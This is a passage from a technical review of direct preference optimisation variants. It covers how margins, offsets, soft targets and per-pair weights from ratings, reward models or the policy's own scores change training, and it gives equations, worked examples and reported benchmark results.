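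Collecting several votes per pair helps identify wrong labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. But an annotator with unusual taste also disagrees with the others often, and so looks unreliable. A second model can also be used to check labels. On data without added flips, the pairs that PLC-DPO treated as flipped tended to be ones where an independent reward model also scored the rejected response higher. However, if both models have learned to favour long answers, both will treat a correct label as wrong when the better answer is the shorter one.

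## Margins taken from ratings, annotators and reward models

A preference label records which answer won but not by how much. Several methods add that information from outside the policy, on the principle that a strongly preferred answer should win by more. The idea goes back to the reward model for Llama 2, a family of chat models that Meta released in 2023. Its annotators also said how much better their chosen answer was: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which doubled as "unsure"). The training loss subtracted a margin $m$ that depended on this rating:

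$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin made Llama 2's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart. A reward model is likely to get most of those pairs right without a margin. The margin helped least on close pairs, where errors are most common.

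### An offset for each pair

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought the idea to DPO. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from DPO's score gap $u=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}}=-\log\sigma(u-\gamma),\qquad \gamma=a\,f\big(\text{score}(y_w)-\text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

The scores can come from human ratings, a classifier or a reward model. The function $f$ is increasing. The constant $a$ scales the offsets, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary DPO.

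Every pair starts training with a relative margin of zero, so its initial gradient weight is $\sigma(\gamma)$.

| Score gap $u$ | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

A pair with an offset of 3 starts with about twice the influence of a pair with no offset, and has about ten times the influence once both have reached a gap of 3.

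Amini and colleagues justify the ODPO loss by adding Gumbel noise to each answer's implicit reward. The preferred answer then wins with probability $\sigma(u)$, the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and wins by more than $\gamma$ with probability $\sigma(u-\gamma)$, which ODPO maximises. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out that a loss of this kind is not the likelihood of the observed label. With $u=0$ and $\gamma=1$, each answer has a 27% chance of winning by more than 1, and the remaining 46% is the chance of a smaller lead in either direction.

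The offset can also count the same information twice. If a dataset had many labels for each pair, the split among raters would already reflect the strength of the preference, and the offset would add to it. With 80% agreement and an offset of 1, the optimal policy implies a 92% chance that the preferred response wins. A single label per pair contains no such split, so this is a smaller problem in practice.

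Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier for the scores. They measured each run's average reward and KL divergence from the starting model, then identified the Pareto front, the runs that no other run beat on both measures. Every run on the front used ODPO when training used 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% did with 7,500. When the aim was to avoid toxic text, every run on the front used ODPO with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, but 57% did with 10,000. On summarisation, where the offsets came from human ratings, ODPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did, on average across sampling temperatures.

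Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with what amounts to ODPO, using the raw UltraFeedback score difference as the offset. A reward model scored the trained model's answers above DPO's 61.3% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a constant margin of 1. They also tried multiplying each pair's loss by the score difference, which Wang and colleagues had found to work better than a margin when training reward models. This beat DPO in only 53.7% of comparisons. After a second epoch the order reversed, with 59.5% for the multiplied loss and 56.1% for the offset, so these results don't show that either use of the scores is better in general.

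### Soft targets

An offset never tells the policy to stop widening a gap. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, instead convert the difference in quality $m$ into a target probability, $p=\sigma(a\,m)$, and train the policy to match it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMPO}}=-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$$

The gradient weight is $p-\sigma(u)$, which is zero at $u=a\,m$ and negative for larger $u$. MMPO is cDPO's label smoothing with an amount of smoothing that depends on the pair. Two answers with equal ratings have a target of 50%, so their initial weight is zero, whereas ODPO still pushes them apart with an initial weight of 0.50. MMPO's initial weight is 0.23 for $a\,m=1$ and 0.45 for $a\,m=3$.

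Kim and colleagues trained Gemma models on UltraFeedback and on SHP, a collection of replies to Reddit posts. They based the quality difference on GPT-4's ratings for UltraFeedback and on users' votes for SHP. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
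| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The differences on UltraFeedback are too small to mean much on a benchmark that barely separates training methods. On SHP they are larger, and DPO made the 7B model worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that noise in human preferences explains this. They also sampled SHP evenly across score differences, so the data kept many close pairs, which DPO trains on as if they were clear wins.

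They also used RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, to measure the accuracy of the UltraFeedback models' implicit rewards, which is different from their ranking accuracy. MMPO raised average reward accuracy from 73.0% to 75.6% for the 7B model and from 59.4% to 62.3% for the 2B model. The 7B model's accuracy rose by 6 points on reasoning but fell by 2.6 points on safety.

Many datasets have no ratings. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, get the soft targets from a model. Their method, DP3O, first trains a separate preference model on the same pairs. This model starts from the same checkpoint as the policy and has one extra linear layer that outputs a reward. Its estimate $\hat p$ that the preferred answer wins is then mixed with the recorded label:

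$$p=\lambda+(1-\lambda)\,\hat p$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is DPO. With $\lambda=0.2$ and $\hat p=0.7$, the target is 76%, and the pair's weight reaches zero at $u=1.15$. If $\hat p$ is instead 0.3, which contradicts the label, the target is 44%, so the policy learns a slight preference for the answer labelled rejected.

A separate preference model can help even though it is trained on the same pairs and so can't contain more information about preferences than they do. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a model is easier to fit well, because its final layer reduces each answer to one number, while DPO's implicit reward adds up log-ratios for every token over the whole vocabulary. In a test with randomly flipped labels, the implicit model memorised them, while the explicit model stayed at chance level. The preference model therefore seems to filter out some of the noise that DPO would fit.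 Results got worse when they used an implicit model to produce the soft targets instead.

The paper's controlled experiment used Pythia 2.8B and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. A larger reward model both generated the preference labels and judged the results. DP3O's average win rate was 68.0%, compared with 63.3% for DPO and 64.6% for distilled DPO, which fits the preference model's reward differences with a squared error. Iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers between rounds of training, reached 72.7%. The paper calls DP3O's performance comparable to iterative DPO's, but DP3O closed only about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. DP3O also performed best among the offline methods when 30% of labels were flipped.

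On UltraFeedback, DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. Distilled DPO scored 16.6% and 17.3% respectively. The DPO figures come from the SimPO paper, so differences in training set-up may account for some of these small gains.

### Whether close pairs should count for more

ODPO and MMPO both give clear preferences more influence than close ones. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, does the opposite, on the grounds that obvious pairs invite overfitting while close pairs contain the subtle distinctions that a policy still has to learn. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model and computes its gap $g=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ for each pair. It then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

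$$w(g)=\frac{\sigma(c\,g)}{\sigma(g)}$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 for small gaps, equal to 1 at a chosen threshold $\tau$, and below 1 for large gaps. If the reward model contradicts the label by $\tau$ or more, the weight is 1, because the formula would otherwise produce very large values.

Suppose $g=1$, so that 73% of raters prefer one answer, and $c=2$. Labels for the more popular answer get a weight of 1.20, and labels for the other get 0.44. Over many raters, the weighted labels split 88:12, and the optimal score gap doubles from 1 to 2. Most of this change comes from the lower weight on labels that contradict the reward model's ranking. When a pair has only one label, the weight scales its gradient but does not give the score gap a finite target.

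The formula does much less to damp easy pairs. For a pair with a gap of 8 and a threshold below 8, the optimal score gap would fall only from 8.0 to 7.3 even if $c$ were 0, its lowest allowed value. This is consistent with Rho's ablation, in which amplifying close pairs without damping easy ones worked about as well as the full method, and often better.

Rho tested MADPO by training a 270-million-parameter Gemma model to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier assigned rewards between −3 and 3, and these rewards plus random noise determined the labels. When the starting model had written both answers in each pair, the trained model's answers averaged a reward of 2.23 with MADPO and 1.62 with DPO. When one answer was always a real negative review, which made the pairs easier and less informative, the averages were 1.95 and 1.48. Rho reports the best of six MADPO settings on each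 dataset but only one DPO setting. The true rewards can't differ by more than 6, so the settings with thresholds of 7 and 10 would have amplified every pair if the reward model had learned the right scale.

This is a favourable setting for amplifying close pairs. A single score determined all the preferences, and a reward model trained on 10,000 labels could learn that score well enough to correct noisy labels on close pairs. Human preferences are less uniform, and weak ones are less reliable. Khorasani and colleagues checked this on HelpSteer3 by hiding one annotator's vote at a time and keeping only cases where the remaining annotators agreed on the better answer. The hidden vote matched theirs 96.4% of the time when their average preference strength was at most 1.5 out of 3, and 100% of the time when it was higher. The dataset's filtering inflates both rates, but the difference between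 them supports giving clear preferences more weight when human labels are the only available signal.

### Comparing two preferences

Ratings require annotators to use a scale consistently. Chittepu and colleagues avoid the scale by asking which of two preference pairs shows the clearer preference. The pairs can have different prompts. If an annotator finds the preference in pair $s$ stronger than that in pair $w$, the score gap of $w$ becomes the target margin for $s$:

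$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PoP}}=-\log\sigma\big(u_s-\mathrm{clip}_{[0,10]}(\bar u_w)\big)$$

"PoP" stands for preference over preferences, and the full method is DPO-PoP. A slowly updated copy of the policy computes $\bar u_w$, and no gradient flows through it, because otherwise the policy could lower its loss by reversing the weaker preference. Clipping stops the margins from growing without limit, which would make training unstable.

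For example, if the weaker pair has a gap of 1.2 and the stronger one 0.5, the stronger pair's weight is $\sigma(0.7)=0.67$, compared with 0.38 under DPO. The gaps are all zero at the start, so DPO-PoP begins as plain DPO and its margins grow as the policy learns. The policy's own scores determine the size of the margin, because the annotations only put pairs in order.

Chittepu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which preference pairs to compare with each other. Random sampling draws two pairs, records which is stronger and trains only on that one, so clearer preferences get more updates. With twice as many comparisons as pairs, it trains on the clearest preferences about four times each, typical ones about twice and the weakest hardly at all. Iterative sampling compares every pair with two weaker ones, so all pairs get equal training.

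The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and UltraFeedback, with the dataset's scores in place of an annotator. In the table, accuracy means reward accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The judge for the win rate against DPO is UltraRM, a reward model itself trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
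| DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – | 11.7% |
| Score difference as offset | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost 9 points over DPO, while random sampling left it unchanged. Yet answers from random sampling won more often than those from iterative sampling. A second reward model, not trained on UltraFeedback, also ranked random sampling first. Chittepu and colleagues found that the iterative version got more close pairs right but fewer clear ones. They suspect that it overfits noisy distinctions between similar answers.

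In a further test, replacing the comparisons with coin flips slightly raised the iterative version's accuracy but lowered its win rate. The accuracy gain therefore can't come from the information in the comparisons. One likely explanation is that flipping a comparison makes the policy train on the weaker pair. Coin flips would then increase the training on close pairs, where the iterative version had already gained most of its accuracy.

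They also tried real annotations, for which GPT-4.1 compared randomly matched preferences from a sample of 5,000. Its judgements matched the order implied by UltraFeedback's scores 75% of the time. Accuracy was again almost the same as DPO's, at 63.0% against 62.8%. UltraRM scored the model's answers higher than DPO's 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the score-based offset. On AlpacaEval 2, the two methods' length-controlled win rates, 11.1% and 10.4%, were within each other's margin of error.

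### Noise that differs between prompts

A vague prompt can produce inconsistent preferences even when annotators feel strongly. Khorasani and colleagues therefore combine a margin for the strength of the preference with a noise scale $q(x)$ for the prompt. In their model, the chance that one answer wins is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

so a larger $q$ moves every preference on that prompt closer to 50:50. The method, UNM-DPO, takes the rated strength as the margin $\gamma$, which is 1, 2 or 3 on HelpSteer's scale. It has two versions, which put different quantities into the logistic loss:

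$$\text{advantage-only: }\frac{u}{q(x)}-\gamma\qquad\qquad \text{whole-residual: }\frac{u-\gamma}{q(x)}$$

Suppose the strength and the noise scale are both 2. The advantage-only version divides the score gap by the noise scale and then subtracts the margin, so the gap has to exceed 4 to meet the margin. The whole-residual version subtracts the margin before dividing, so a gap of 2 is enough, and the noise scale only makes the loss less sensitive to shortfalls. The advantage-only version therefore requires the largest gaps on the noisiest prompts, which is hard to justify if noise is a reason for caution.

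The noise scale $q$ is hard to find because a single comparison cannot determine it. Even if we knew that a pair's whole-residual score was exactly 1 and its margin was 2, the reward difference could be 3 with $q = 1$, or 4 with $q = 2$. Three answers to the same prompt can determine $q$. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a margin of 1. The reward differences for A–B and B–C must add up to the one for A–C, but their margins add up to 2 instead of 1. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third therefore cancels the unknown rewards and leaves $-1/q$.

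Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the scores determine $q$ if and only if the margins cannot be written as differences between fixed numbers assigned to the answers. Prompts in real datasets almost never meet this condition. Of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts in their training data, 22,112 have only one distinct pair of answers. Just 12 HelpSteer3 prompts and no HelpSteer2 prompts satisfy the condition.

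The method therefore estimates the scale from patterns across prompts. It splits the prompts into five groups and trains five pilot models with DPO and strength-based margins, each on four of the groups. Each pilot then scores the group it was not trained on. A small network learns to predict $q$ from features of the prompt, using the whole-residual loss on these held-out scores. A larger $q$ lowers the loss when the pilot's score gap falls short of the margin, and a smaller $q$ lowers it when the gap exceeds the margin. The network's output stays between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts. The network is then frozen while the final policy trains.

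The resulting scale measures how far the pilots fall short, which may reflect vague prompts, hard tasks or flaws in the pilots. Answer length can also distort the scale. Khorasani and colleagues construct a case in which two prompts differ only in how much their answers vary in length, and the fit still assigns them different noise scales. Their final version, ULNM-DPO-WR, removes this effect by dividing each answer's log-ratio by the answer's token count, both when fitting the scale and when training the policy. To compensate for the division at the typical answer length of about 365 tokens, they use a coefficient of 18.2 instead of 0.05 on HelpSteer3.

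When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on HelpSteer3, a Skywork reward model preferred the answers of the ULNM-DPO-WR policy to those of the DPO policy on 65.3% of 800 prompts. With the scale $q$ fixed at 1 instead of learned, the figure was 56.6%. In a direct comparison, the learned-scale version beat the fixed-scale version 57.7% of the time. Learning the scale therefore seems to help, whatever the scale measures, though each policy comes from a single training run.

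### Costs of the extra information

Errors in the outside signal directly change the margin. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of 1 in an ODPO offset shifts the pair's target relative margin by 10 nats. The reward model in the earlier Schrödinger's cat example scored a longer, wrong answer 0.19 above the correct one. If such a model supplied both the label and the offset, the policy would learn the wrong preference with slightly more weight. Rho proves that errors in MADPO's reward model have a bounded effect on its loss, and that part of the bound shrinks with more data. But the bound compares the trained reward model with an ideal one that matches the true preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, and it doesn't protect against a bias that the labels share.

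Human ratings don't depend on a reward model, but they are coarse. Converting HelpSteer's three levels of preference strength into offsets of 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the steps between levels are equal, and Khorasani and colleagues say that their check of the annotators' votes doesn't establish this. When annotators score each answer separately, their scores may be inconsistent even if they agree on which answer is better.

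The amount of extra computation varies widely. ODPO and MMPO add almost none if a dataset already has ratings. In the Pythia experiment, DP3O took 1.55 hours, including the preference model, compared with 0.92 for DPO. DPO-PoP took 20.7 hours, compared with 8.4 for one epoch of DPO, mainly because it made twice as many updates. Two epochs of DPO with any of the simpler margins still won fewer comparisons than DPO-PoP with random sampling. For the 8B version of ULNM-DPO-WR, the five pilots needed 1,133 updates in total, while the final policy needed 150.

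Annotation may cost more than computing. To compare two preferences, an annotator has to read up to two prompts and four answers, and the GPT-4.1 experiment used about two such comparisons for every preference pair. Chittepu and colleagues chose comparisons because earlier research found that people compare items more reliably than they rate them. However, all their comparisons came from dataset scores or GPT-4.1, so whether people can reliably compare the strength of two preferences remains untested.

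## Margins computed from the model's own scores

Ratings and reward models require labour or computation, but training already produces the probabilities of both answers in every pair. Several methods use these probabilities to estimate how hard a pair is and adjust its influence. This adds little training time. Sun and colleagues measured a 0.5% increase when they added their method, γ-PO, to SimPO. However, the model's own mistakes, such as a learned preference for long answers, distort the estimate.

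### One β for each batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that the best $\beta$ depends on how different the two answers in a pair are. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the answers are often close, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of Pythia 1.4B from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected answers with a small model's output, which made the pairs easier to tell apart, a larger $\beta$ helped.

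Their method sets $\beta$ separately for each batch. Let $u=\beta_0(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be DPO's score gap at a default $\beta_0$, usually 0.1. Then

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta_0\big[1+\alpha\,(u_{\text{batch}}-\bar u)\big]$$

where $u_{\text{batch}}$ is the batch average, $\bar u$ is a running average over training, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. As in ordinary DPO, a larger $\beta$ makes the weight of an easy pair fade sooner.

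The published rule has no lower limit, so $\beta$ turns negative when the batch average is more than $1/\alpha$ below the running average. DPO's gradient contains $\beta$ as a factor, so training on that batch would push the policy towards the rejected answer in every pair. With $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is a shortfall of 2, or 20 nats at $\beta_0=0.1$. If the gaps of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 64 pairs almost never falls that far, but a single pair's gap does about 16% of the time.

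This may help explain why setting $\beta$ for each pair worked badly. On a mixture with 40% easy pairs, DPO won 29% of comparisons, the batch rule 35% and the per-pair rule 17%. Wu, Xie and colleagues attribute the poor result to outliers, whose gaps became more extreme under the per-pair rule.

The batch rule treats all pairs in a batch alike, but a separate filter keeps only 80% of them, sampling pairs with a probability that follows a bell curve around $\bar u$. If the gaps are normally distributed and the batch is large, a pair with an average gap is kept about 94% of the time, and a pair two standard deviations from the average about 31% of the time. The filter is therefore most likely to remove very easy pairs and badly misranked ones.

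The full method raised the win rate of Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue data from 51.5% to 57.1%. The changing $\beta$ alone raised it to 55.2%, and the filter alone to 53.4%. For the 410-million-parameter model, the filter helped more than the changing $\beta$. On AlpacaEval 2, the method's length-controlled win rate was 2.6 points higher than DPO's on Mistral-Instruct and 2.9 points higher on Llama-3-Instruct.

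### Higher targets for clearer pairs

γ-PO changes the target margin and leaves $\beta$ alone. Sun and colleagues choose the targets $\gamma_i$ for $n$ pairs by minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_i-\log\sigma(s_i-\gamma_i)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform}),\qquad p_i=\frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j\gamma_j}$$

The first term lowers every target, and it pushes hardest on pairs with small or negative score gaps. The second penalises unequal targets, but not a uniform drop in all of them, so something else has to hold their average in place. If the average stays at the starting value $\gamma_0$, the solution satisfies

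$$\gamma_i=\gamma_0\,\frac{e^{-\gamma_0 w_i/\tau}}{\frac1n\sum_j e^{-\gamma_0 w_j/\tau}},\qquad w_i=\sigma(\gamma_i-s_i)$$

The target therefore follows an S-shaped curve, low for small gaps and high for large ones. Sun and colleagues plot the same shape from their runs.

With $\gamma_0=\tau=1$, pairs with score gaps of 3, 0 and −3 get targets of 1.47, 0.87 and 0.66. Compared with a constant target of 1, the easy pair's weight rises from 0.12 to 0.18 and the ambiguous pair's falls from 0.73 to 0.70. The misranked pair's weight falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. Even a target of zero would leave it at 0.95, so lowering the target does little to protect the model from a badly misranked pair with a wrong label.

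γ-PO raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.1 to 1.9 points on three models and by 5.7 on Qwen2.5-7B. The benchmark's standard error is about 1.4 points, so only the last gain is clear. The gains on Arena-Hard were larger, at 2.2 to 6.7 points.

Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to protection from unreliable labels, but their noise test doesn't support this. If γ-PO worked mainly by resisting wrong labels, its lead over SimPO should have grown when they flipped some of the labels for Mistral-Instruct. Averaged over both benchmarks, the lead was 2.1 points with no added flips, 1.4 with 10% and 1.6 with 20%.

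### A target from the relative margin

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, keep SimPO's per-token score and add an adjustment to its constant target:

$$\gamma_i=\gamma+\alpha\,\frac{M_i-\mu}{\sigma_M},\qquad M_i=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma_M$ are the mean and standard deviation of $M$ over the dataset. A pair with an average relative margin gets a target of $\gamma$, a pair one standard deviation above average gets $\gamma+\alpha$, and a pair one standard deviation below gets $\gamma-\alpha$. No gradient flows through the target. When Wu, Wang and colleagues let gradients flow through it, so that the policy could reduce its loss by lowering the target, the length-controlled win rate on one Llama-3 model fell from 58.7% to 2.7%.

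The relative margin measures progress since the start of training, so the pairs that count as easy under AlphaDPO differ from those under γ-PO. In the earlier example, the policy margin rose from −3 to −1. The pair is still misranked, but its relative margin is +2, which may be well above average. AlphaDPO would then raise the pair's target and keep increasing its margin, whereas DPO would give the pair less weight.

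The AlphaDPO paper describes $\alpha=1$ as bringing the method into line with DPO, but the reference margin enters with the opposite sign. DPO gives a pessimistic pair a low target, whereas AlphaDPO gives it a higher one for the same policy margin. An ablation suggests that the sign matters on at least one model, Mistral-Instruct. There, an adjustment using only the reference model lowered SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 30.2% to 28.6% with DPO's sign, but did about as well as full AlphaDPO (32.3%) with the sign reversed. On Llama-3, the two signs gave the same result.

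Across four settings, AlphaDPO beat SimPO by 1.0 to 3.1 points on this measure. But on the Llama-3 model just mentioned, removing the constant lowered the score by 7.5 points, while removing the adaptive part lowered it by 3.1. Wu, Wang and colleagues also found that increasing $\alpha$ hardly changed the likelihood of preferred answers, whereas increasing SimPO's constant lowered it.

### A ratio in place of a difference

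A constant target margin suits some datasets much better than others. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on close pairs. Lowering the target margin $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49%. On easier pairs, with a larger $\beta$, the same change only moved the win rate from 31% to 30%.

Their method replaces SimPO's score gap with a ratio. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers. Then

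$$m=\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi-m)^2$$

The ratio $m$ is always between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ cancels out of it. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, so a pair that has passed the target $\xi$ has almost no further effect on training. The denominator is held constant when the gradient is computed.

The target $\xi$ is the same for every pair, but the lead in nats needed to reach it is larger for less predictable text. A pair reaches $\xi=0.35$ when $a_l$ is 2.08 times $a_w$. If the preferred answer averages −0.3 nats per token, the rejected one has to average −0.62, a lead of 0.32. If the preferred answer averages −0.9, the required lead is 0.97.

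Below the target, the gradient weight is proportional to $(\xi-m)/|a_w+a_l|$. Unlike the logistic weight, it doesn't level off as the ranking gets worse. With $\xi=0.35$ and equal denominators, a misranked pair at $m=-0.3$ has 1.9 times the weight of an ambiguous pair at $m=0$, and an easy pair at $m=0.3$ has one seventh of the ambiguous pair's weight.

Fan and colleagues set $\xi$ from the untrained policy's ratios on the training pairs. They use the 95th percentile if a strong reward model chose the pairs and the 99.9th if a weaker one did. On one Llama-3 dataset the 99.9th percentile gave $\xi=0.9$, which requires $a_l$ to be 19 times $a_w$. Few pairs can reach that ratio, so in that setting training mostly keeps pushing pairs towards the target without reaching it.

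ξ-DPO beat AlphaDPO's length-controlled win rate by 0.5 to 2.0 points in three settings and trailed by 1.2 in the fourth. The scores for AlphaDPO and the older methods match those in the AlphaDPO paper, so these were probably not fresh runs under identical conditions. The flat part of the loss proved essential. With a plain squared error, which pulls pairs back once they pass the target, the win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% of the untrained model.

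### Methods that spare hard pairs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, start from the finding by Chen and colleagues that DPO corrects few misranked pairs. If training can't fix these pairs, its effort might do more good elsewhere. FocalPO multiplies DPO's loss by a power of the modelled probability that the preferred answer wins, $p=\sigma(u)$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-p^{k}\log p,\qquad \text{gradient weight}=p^{k}(1-p)(1+k\log p)$$

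With the paper's $k=0.05$, the weight of an easy pair ($u=3$) stays at 0.05, while that of an ambiguous pair ($u=0$) drops from 0.50 to 0.47 and that of a misranked pair ($u=-3$) drops from 0.95 to 0.69. The paper describes the weight as highest near a gap of zero, but under its formula the weight peaks near −2.2. A misranked pair has more weight than an ambiguous one unless its gap is below about −6.9.

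FocalPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% on Llama-3-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% on Mistral-Base. It beat SimPO by 1.0 point on both models. When Liu, Yu and colleagues instead used the factor $1-p$ to emphasise misranked pairs, the model did worse than one trained with DPO.

This does not prove that misranked pairs are best left alone. FocalPO calls a pair misranked when $u$ is negative, which means that the policy has moved away from the label since training began, whereas Chen and colleagues meant pairs in which the rejected answer has the higher probability. All pairs start with $u=0$, so FocalPO initially treats a pair whose rejected answer is ahead by 50 nats of log-probability like any other.

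The two factors also differ greatly in strength. The factor $1-p$ gives the pair at −3 about 235 times the weight of the pair at +3, compared with 20 times for DPO and 15 for FocalPO. On Mistral-Base, where $\beta=0.01$, a relative margin of 50 nats makes $u$ only 0.5. A pair at −50 nats has 1.57 times the weight of one at +50 under FocalPO and 1.65 times under DPO. This difference is small to account for a visible gain.

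*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes MixDPO, which measures a pair's difficulty by the difference between the dataset's ratings of its two answers, not by the policy's scores. (A separate method based on preference strength has the same name.) MixDPO sorts the pairs from easy to hard and trains on the easy ones with DPO at its usual weight. If the ratings differ by less than 0.5, it replaces the preference loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer. It applies the same rule to misranked pairs.

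The reasoning is that two similar answers share many words, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other. *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) also argued that DPO learns poorly from such pairs, and found that, by a reward model's scores, they made up almost half of Anthropic's dialogue data. To test the effect, Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Results were best with the set that had the largest rating differences and worst with the set that had the smallest.

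They also compared ways to finish training after the same DPO stage on the easier pairs. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the hard pairs gave a higher length-controlled win rate than dropping those pairs or continuing with DPO. This is good evidence for the final fine-tuning stage, although fine-tuning on preferred answers from easy pairs might have worked as well.

On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a higher length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate than DPO (14.4% against 9.4%) but a lower Arena-Hard win rate (16.6% against 20.4%). The cutoff of 0.5 sent about 12% of pairs to fine-tuning. Raising it to 1.5 sent half of them and reduced the AlpacaEval win rate to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. Comparing the two responses therefore still seems necessary for most pairs with a modest difference in ratings.

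In *RMO* (Reward Margin Optimization), Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) remove pairs before the main training run. They first train a trial model on all the data, then remove each pair that the starting model misranked and whose policy margin fell further during the trial. They keep misranked pairs whose margin improved, which makes this test more selective than one based on a single score.

RMO then often removes pairs on which the trial model's margin is close to zero. The printed formula does the reverse, keeping pairs with small margins and dropping those with large ones. The paper reports that about 6% of pairs were removed, which fits the description in the text better, because the cutoff of 14 nats was small relative to the policy margins' standard deviation of around 140.

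With random batches, the filter raised DPO's length-controlled win rate against the starting model by 2.1 to 3.7 points on four small models. When Ru and colleagues arranged each batch to contain a wide range of margins, filtering added 0.0 to 1.6 points. The full method, which also adds a loss term to widen margins, beat plain DPO by 5.3 to 5.8 points. Removing more than about 10% of the pairs worsened the results.

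### The same three pairs under every rule

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, take the opposite side and give ambiguous and misranked pairs the largest targets. They argue that a gap in log-probability is a poor guide to difficulty because stock phrases such as "That's a great question" are likely after any prompt. Their method, RMiPO, subtracts each answer's log-probability without the prompt. If $d$ is the remaining difference between the two answers, the target is

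$$\gamma_{\min}+(\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\,d)}$$

An easy pair's target shrinks towards $\gamma_{\min}$, while a pair with $d\le0$ keeps $\gamma_{\max}$. AMaPO, from Deng and colleagues, presses hardest on misranked pairs.

The table compares the rules on three pairs with score gaps of 3, 0 and −3. Each row shows each pair's share of the total gradient weight, since relative weights matter more than absolute ones.

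| Rule | Easy | Ambiguous | Misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3% | 33% | 64% |
| Constant target of 1 | 7% | 40% | 54% |
| β-DPO, with its filter | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| γ-PO | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| AlphaDPO | 10% | 39% | 52% |
| ξ-DPO | 5% | 33% | 62% |
| FocalPO | 4% | 39% | 57% |
| RMiPO | 3% | 46% | 52% |
| MixDPO, ambiguous pair fine-tuned | 5% | no preference loss | 95% |
| RMO, misranked pair removed | 9% | 91% | – |

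These figures are calculated using the same gaps in each method's own score, although real scores would differ. β-DPO uses its default $\beta$, and its gaps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. AlphaDPO uses the same standard deviation, with $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. The ratios for ξ-DPO are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, with $\xi=0.35$. RMiPO's targets range from 0 to 2, with $d$ equal to the gap. The RMO row is for the case where the thinning keeps the ambiguous pair.

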